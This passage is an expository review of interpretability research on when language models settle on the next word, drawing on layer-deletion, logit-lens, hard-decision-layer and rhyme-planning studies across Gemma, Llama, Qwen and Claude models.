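Checking Gemma-3-12B, the other model that Chlapanis and colleagues studied, would help show whether the step is peculiar to Gemma-3-4B. The SAEs for both models were trained with the same recipe, so if the step also appeared in Gemma-3-12B, the recipe could still be the cause. If it did not appear, that would count against any explanation based on what last layers generally do.

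## Whether a readable word is a decided word

The last premise of the argument from the Gemma-3-4B counts is that the model decides on the next word in the layers where the number of next-word features rises. Whether this is true depends on what "decide" means, because no component of the network records a choice.

### Four senses of deciding

People who say that a model has decided on "surprise" by a certain layer could mean any of four things:

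- The word is *readable*: some tool can recover it from the vector.
- The word is *leading*: it ranks first when a lens reads the vector.
- The word is *settled*: no later layer puts another word ahead of it.
- The layer is *decisive*: changing the vector there changes the word that comes out.

An invented ten-layer model at the end of the birthday riddle shows how each can hold without the next:

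| After layer | What holds | What does not hold yet |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Readable: a trained classifier can tell riddles for "surprise" from other riddles | Leading: a lens ranks "surprise" 40th |
| 5 | Leading: "surprise" ranks first | Settled: layer 6 puts "party" ahead |
| 7 | Settled: "surprise" ranks first from here to the top | Decisive: if someone erases it here, layer 8 gathers the clues again and restores it |
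| 9 | Decisive: erasing it here makes the model output "party" | – |

A layer can also be decisive long before the word is readable, because corrupting the vector at the bottom of the model would change almost any output. Commitment therefore requires both that the word is settled and that the layer is decisive for that word in particular.

The feature counts show at most that something about the noun is readable. Lenses show which word is leading at each layer, and settling depth shows the layer at which that word stops changing in a run without intervention. Only an intervention can show that a layer is decisive.

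### Deleting and swapping layers

If a single layer made the decision, removing that layer should change the output. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested this on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The researchers either deleted one layer, passing the vector straight from the layer below to the layer above, or swapped two neighbouring layers. They then compared the predictions with the intact model's on text from a large mixed collection.

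The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original top-1 accuracy without retraining. Swapping layers did less harm than deleting them. Most of the damage came from changes near the start and end of the stack. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions in every model, spreading them thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did the same in some models, but GPT-2 largely kept its predictions.

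The damage from removing the first layer is poor evidence that the model decides the next word early. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, and without it all the later layers receive vectors unlike any in training.

The result makes it unlikely that most predictions depend on a single middle layer, but it is compatible with a decision spread over several. Suppose "surprise" trails "party" by 1 logit after layer 16, and each of the eight layers from 17 to 24 moves it up by 0.5, so that it finishes 3 ahead. Deleting any one of the eight still leaves it 2.5 ahead, so no single deletion would reveal that the lead changed in those layers.

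From these experiments and earlier findings, Lad and colleagues propose four stages of inference. The last column applies them to the riddle:

| Stage | What the layers do | Sign of it | At "a" in the birthday riddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Great sensitivity to deletion, attention to nearby tokens | Join "planned" and "a" |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of the meaning | Meaning becomes easier to read, but the prediction hardly improves | Represent friends hiding something |
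| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate words | Prediction neurons appear and the prediction narrows | Raise "surprise" and "party" |
| Residual sharpening | Suppress what no longer helps | Suppression neurons appear and the prediction narrows further | Lower the weaker candidates |

To locate the boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling, Lad and colleagues trained classifiers to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "river bank" and "robbed bank". The classifiers were most accurate in the middle layers. According to the logit lens, the model's predictions stayed spread over many words until about that depth, then began to narrow steadily. Lad and colleagues describe the model from this point as "gradually committing to a particular output".

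On this account, the steep rise in Gemma-3-4B would fall in the prediction ensembling stage. A decision would then begin near the middle layers and finish later. In another experiment consistent with this, Lad and colleagues ran a block of five layers twice. Repeating blocks in the upper half of the model made the final prediction more concentrated. Repeating them at around 80 to 90 per cent of the depth even improved scores on some benchmarks, so layers that high up can still affect which answer the model gives.

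The stages are a hypothesis, as Lad and colleagues say. The boundaries between them are approximate, several stages may share a layer, and individual tokens may follow other paths. The third stage is also not independent support for the neuron counts of Gurnee and colleagues, because it relies on the same method of classifying neurons.

### What the upper half contributes

Lad and colleagues looked at what a missing layer does to the output. Its effect on the layers above can show whether those layers build on its work. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten mathematical word problems. If $u^{l}$ is what layer $l$ normally adds to the vector, and $\bar u^{\,l}$ is what it adds after they have skipped a lower layer $s$, the effect of $s$ on $l$ is

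$$E_{s \to l} = \frac{\lVert u^{l} - \bar u^{\,l} \rVert_2}{\lVert u^{l} \rVert_2}.$$

A value of 0 means layer $l$ adds exactly what it would have added anyway, and a value of 1 means the change is as large as the original contribution. Csordás and colleagues took the highest value over all positions and problems, so a layer that matters only occasionally would still register.

Skipping a layer in the lower half strongly changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the upper half changed those additions much less but affected the model's predictions about as much. So the upper layers matter for the output but work largely independently of one another.

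This is some evidence against the idea that the model first selects a category for the next word and then a word within it, which Chlapanis and colleagues suggested for Gemma-3-4B. If layer 20 selected a category and layer 25 acted on it, skipping layer 20 should change what layer 25 adds. It isn't decisive, because a small change in the direction of $u^{l}$ could carry the category while barely affecting $E_{s \to l}$.

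Csordás and colleagues then skipped layers only up to a certain position in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the upper half now had hardly any effect, except for a few near the very top. So the information the lower half adds at "a" is used for both the next word and later ones, while most of what the upper half adds is used only for the next word. This is some of the best evidence for a shift from context to prediction, because it uses interventions and no SAE. It also implies that pre-caching, the preparation of information for later tokens, happens mostly in the lower half.

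Two other measurements changed at about the same depth. The size of each layer's contribution, relative to the vector it was added to, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. In much of the lower half, contributions tended to point against the existing vector, which suggests that those layers erase information, while in the upper half they tended to point along it and strengthen it. The logit lens's predictions also began to approach the model's final prediction at this depth.

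Csordás and colleagues conclude that the upper half mainly refines the probabilities of the next word, which they consider a wasteful use of so many layers. They point to earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on MMLU but a larger effect on mathematics. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports the same under-use of depth in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, across training methods and tasks.

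Refining a prediction can still change which word is most probable. If "party" has a probability of 0.32 and "surprise" 0.30, a small refinement is enough to put "surprise" ahead. The experiments show that the upper layers depend little on one another's output, but not how often those layers change the most probable word.

Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps from every layer of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to every layer of one with 14 billion. Each layer of the larger model was easiest to predict from the layer at the same relative depth in the smaller one, so it makes sense to compare depths as percentages within a model family.

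### The hard decision layer

*The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested four models on multiple-choice questions covering common sense, school science and academic subjects up to graduate level. The questions came from four datasets, with 100 sampled from each. Every question had four options, and the models were asked for the letter of the correct option.

They used the logit lens to rank the four letters after every layer. If $\bar r_l$ is the average rank, after layer $l$, of the letter that the model eventually chooses, the hard decision layer is the one where this rank improves most:

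$$l_{\mathrm{HDL}} = \arg\max_{l}\left(\bar r_{l-1} - \bar r_{l}\right)$$

An option picked at random would have an average rank of 2.5. These are the results for CommonsenseQA, the common-sense dataset:

| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before it | Accuracy after it | Accuracy at the last layer | Average rank of the eventual answer, before and at the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 (56%) | 24% | 63% | 80% | 2.54, 1.52 |
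| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 (63%) | 45% | 68% | 76% | 1.97, 1.36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 (69%) | 26% | 87% | 86% | 2.42, 1.01 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 (80%) | 30% | 56% | 72% | 2.45, 1.73 |

In Qwen3-4B, the answer letters are in nearly random order up to layer 24, and one layer later the eventual answer ranks first in at least 99 per cent of the questions. The change happened at the same layer in all four datasets, after fine-tuning, and with three or five options instead of four.

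The term "hard decision layer" fits the other models less well. In Granite, an average rank of 1.73 means that the eventual answer did not yet rank first in at least 24 per cent of the questions, because no letter can rank lower than fourth. For Llama the minimum is 17 per cent. Accuracy in both models also rose by 16 or 17 percentage points after the supposed decision. Any model whose ranking improves at all has a hard decision layer by definition, since even a gradual curve has a steepest step. Finding that step at the same layer across datasets is better evidence of a decision than finding one at all, but on the hardest dataset it moved from layer 18 to 23 in Llama and from 32 to 33 in Granite.

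Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal varied the questions, the labels and the training, but they only read the vectors and did not change them at any layer. Still, the logit lens skips all the layers above the one it reads, so Qwen's 87 per cent shows that its top eleven layers are not needed for this dataset. Whether those layers would correct the answer if someone altered the vector at layer 25 remains untested.

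The sudden step could also mark the conversion from an option's content to its letter. A model might represent "a kitchen" as the right option well before it represents that this option is labelled B. The labels seem to matter, because using Roman numerals made the change in Qwen more gradual, with accuracy at 57 per cent after layer 25 and 77 per cent at the top.

The Gemma-3-4B riddles list no options and need no such conversion, so a sharp step is less likely. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal had only preliminary results for open-ended text. When Qwen solved mathematical problems in words, its top token also tended to stabilise around layer 25, but less distinctly, and the other candidates showed no clear pattern.

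### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

All these experiments test for a decision at the position just before the word, but in rhyming verse a model may choose the word much earlier. The best-known case comes from a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They used a *cross-layer transcoder*, a variant of the transcoder in which each latent reads from one layer and can write to all the layers above.

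When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", the model ended the second with "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed such latents and activated one for another word, the model often wrote a different line that led up to the new word. According to Jacopin's summary in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), the injected word appeared in 70 per cent of cases in a test on 25 poems. In the example where the researchers varied the position of the intervention, it worked only at the line break.

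This is a serious objection to the idea that models always choose a word in their upper layers just before producing it. The rhyme was readable at the line break, several words in advance, and intervening there changed which word the model produced. But the researchers found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems. "Rabbit" and "habit" were also both active at the line break, so the model may have only narrowed the choice by then.

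Most open models tested so far do not seem to work this way. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear classifiers to predict the rhyme word from the vector at the line break, about eight tokens before the rhyme word. In the largest model of each family, these classifiers did clearly better than classifiers trained on the first position of the new line. But in ordinary text, classifiers trained to predict the word eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess from word frequencies.

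Ma and Rui then tested whether the models use this information. They replaced the vector at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, one layer at a time, and let the model write the second line. In Gemma-3-27B, the new line followed the substituted rhyme in up to 63 per cent of cases (95 per cent confidence interval 48 to 78 per cent). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the effect was close to zero at every layer, even though the rhyme was readable there. Those models instead took the rhyme from the last word of the first line each time they used it.

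So in two large models, a future word was readable at a position where changing the vector made almost no difference. As Ma and Rui mention, this may be because attention at the line break copies information from the rhyme word, but no later computation uses the copy. A latent count at the line break would probably still have reflected the copied information.

In the lower layers of Gemma-3-27B, which is from the same family as Gemma-3-4B, replacing the vector at the rhyme word changed the new line's rhyme, but replacing the vector at the line break did not. Around layer 30 this reversed, and replacing the line-break vector had its strongest effect at layer 33. Ma and Rui traced the transfer from the rhyme word to the line break to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Changing only what these heads carried between the two positions redirected the rhyme in 57 per cent of cases, about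 nine tenths of the effect of replacing the whole vector. The tests used only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast between models was large.

The smaller Gemma 3 models showed no such transfer, although the rhyme was readable at their line breaks too. The evidence from rhymes gives no particular reason to expect Gemma-3-4B to plan anything before the last position of a riddle.

Planning over shorter distances may be more common. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a study of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, counts a model as planning only if its representation of a future word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the text before it. Models that met this standard had features for words such as "accountant" that made them write "an" instead of "a". The ability grew with size, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead in couplets. *What's the plan?*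 (2026) reports that, in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, steering can change both the rhyme and the words that lead up to it. According to Ma and Rui, most of those models kept the relevant information at the last word of the first line.

### Does a small model commit early?

Jacopin makes the stronger claim that two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, commit to an answer early, that certain attention heads carry it to the output, and that no later layer corrects it. Jacopin calls this *prolepsis*.

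In Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin suppressed the latents for one rhyme and injected a latent for "around" at each position in turn. The probability of "around" rose from about 5 in 100 million to 46 per cent, but only when the injection was at the last position of the prompt. Jacopin first presented this as a replication of Anthropic's finding. A correction in July 2026 made clear that the last position is a different site from the one in Anthropic's finding, and that the line break has no causal effect in these models.

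Activating a latent for a word just before the model has to produce it intervenes on the output, so it gives little evidence about whether the model planned the word. With a larger set of latents, the most successful injection was in the last layer. No attention follows that layer, so a change at an earlier position could not have affected the word.

The layer deletions are also hard to interpret. The intact Gemma model rhymed in two of ten couplets, and it rhymed in none when its top four layers were removed. Jacopin takes this as evidence that commitment depends on those layers. But a model that rhymes 20 per cent of the time would produce no rhymes in about 11 per cent of ten-couplet tests. With only the top two layers removed, the model rhymed in eight couplets, so the two layers below those probably do contribute. They are late in the model, at around 85 to 90 per cent of its depth.

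In a separate test of factual recall, Jacopin replaced the vectors at the subject of a sentence in Llama 3.2 1B, four layers at a time. Replacing them in the lowest four layers changed the prediction in 22 per cent of cases, while replacing them in the top four changed it in none of 596 cases. Jacopin concludes that the answer is irrevocable by layer 12. A simpler explanation, which also applies to Haim and McNamee's calendar prompts, is that attention has by then copied the subject to the last position, where the answer may still be undecided.

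In a more relevant test, Jacopin injected a contradictory latent in the top three layers of Gemma 2 2B, at up to twice the strength of the first injection, and the outcome did not change. This suggests that the leading word is hard to replace near the top. But Jacopin acknowledges that this could be a general property of networks that only add to the vector, rather than the effect of a special mechanism that protects a decision.

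### Planned early, produced late

A word chosen at the line break still has to pass through the upper layers at the position where the model produces it. In a model that plans like Gemma-3-27B, this would happen in roughly four steps:

1. At the line break, attention brings in the rhyme from the previous line, and the middle layers represent it or a suitable word there.
2. The model writes the next words. The vector at each new position starts again from the embedding of its own token, with no trace of the plan.
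3. At the position just before the rhyme, an attention head reads the vector at the line break and adds the information to the current one. A plan that forms at layer 30 therefore cannot arrive before layer 31.
4. The remaining layers turn this information into a higher logit for the rhyme word.

An SAE at the final position would find few latents for the rhyme word in the lower layers and many in the upper ones, as in Gemma-3-4B. But the model might have planned the word eight tokens earlier. The rise would show the depth at which the word reaches the final position, but not when in the text the model first represented it.

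Chlapanis and colleagues recorded latents only at the last token of each riddle, so their curves cannot show whether the model works out a word at "a" or attention fetches it from an earlier position. In the birthday riddle, "surprise" could already be a strong candidate at "planned". Applying the SAEs at every position would show where its latents first appear. Replacing the vectors at those positions would show whether the model uses them.

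### A stage, a refinement or a varying depth

These results have led researchers to three views of when a model decides.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal hold that the model commits to its answer at a fixed layer, whose position is a natural property of the architecture. Chlapanis and colleagues make the milder claim that the model starts to decide within a range of layers. This view explains Qwen's multiple-choice results very well. But the sharpest evidence for it comes from a task with four listed answers, and the other three models kept improving after the supposed decision.

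Csordás and colleagues see the upper half of the model as a series of small adjustments to the probabilities, and Lad and colleagues combine a similar idea with their stages. This view fits the findings that models tolerate deleted layers and that upper layers depend only weakly on one another. The adjustments need not all go in the same direction, however. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of seven open models. A latent active at one layer may thus represent something that the next layer partly removes, which is another reason not to treat its appearance as a decision.

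Gupta and colleagues hold that models use different depths for different words, with function words leading much earlier than nouns. Csordás and colleagues, however, found no sign that a model uses more layers when a problem is harder. They summarised each layer's influence on later predictions in a *depth score*,

$$d = \sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\frac{e_l}{\sum_m e_m},$$

where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$. The score rises if later layers matter more. It stayed about the same for harder mathematical problems and for questions that required more steps of reasoning, with 20 examples at each level.

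The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose every layer raises the right word's logit by 0.5 relative to its strongest rival, whatever the text. If "a" starts 1 logit behind as the next word after "planned", it leads after three layers. If "surprise" starts 8 logits behind as the next word after "a", it leads after 17. The right word takes the lead at very different depths even though each layer contributes the same amount. The depth score also measures effects on later tokens, so it is weak evidence of when the next word takes the lead.

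Gradual refinement, in which the leading candidate changes at a different depth for each word, explains more of the evidence than a common decision layer does. It is also compatible with sudden changes on particular tasks and with plans made earlier in the text. On this view, candidates in Gemma-3-4B would gain strength during the rise between layers 17 and 24, and some nouns would be settled by the end of it while others were still undecided.

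Swapping vectors between two riddles could test this. Suppose the answer to one riddle is "surprise", the answer to the other is "cake", and both riddles end in the same word. An experimenter could replace the vector at the last position of the first riddle with that of the second at a chosen layer, then run the remaining layers. If the model still outputs "surprise", the later layers have recovered the answer from the rest of the text. If it outputs "cake", the vector at the last position already determines the output. Repeating this at every layer, for many pairs of nouns, would show the layer at which the output switches for each noun.

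The model may not yet have chosen a word at that depth, because the replaced vector carries the clues about candles and wishes as well as any representation of "cake". A second version should swap only the specific features of the two nouns and keep the rest of the vector unchanged. If this was enough to switch the output from about layer 17 onwards, the features that Chlapanis and colleagues counted would determine the word. If only the full swap worked at those layers, the features would be a sign of the coming word, but later layers could still change it.
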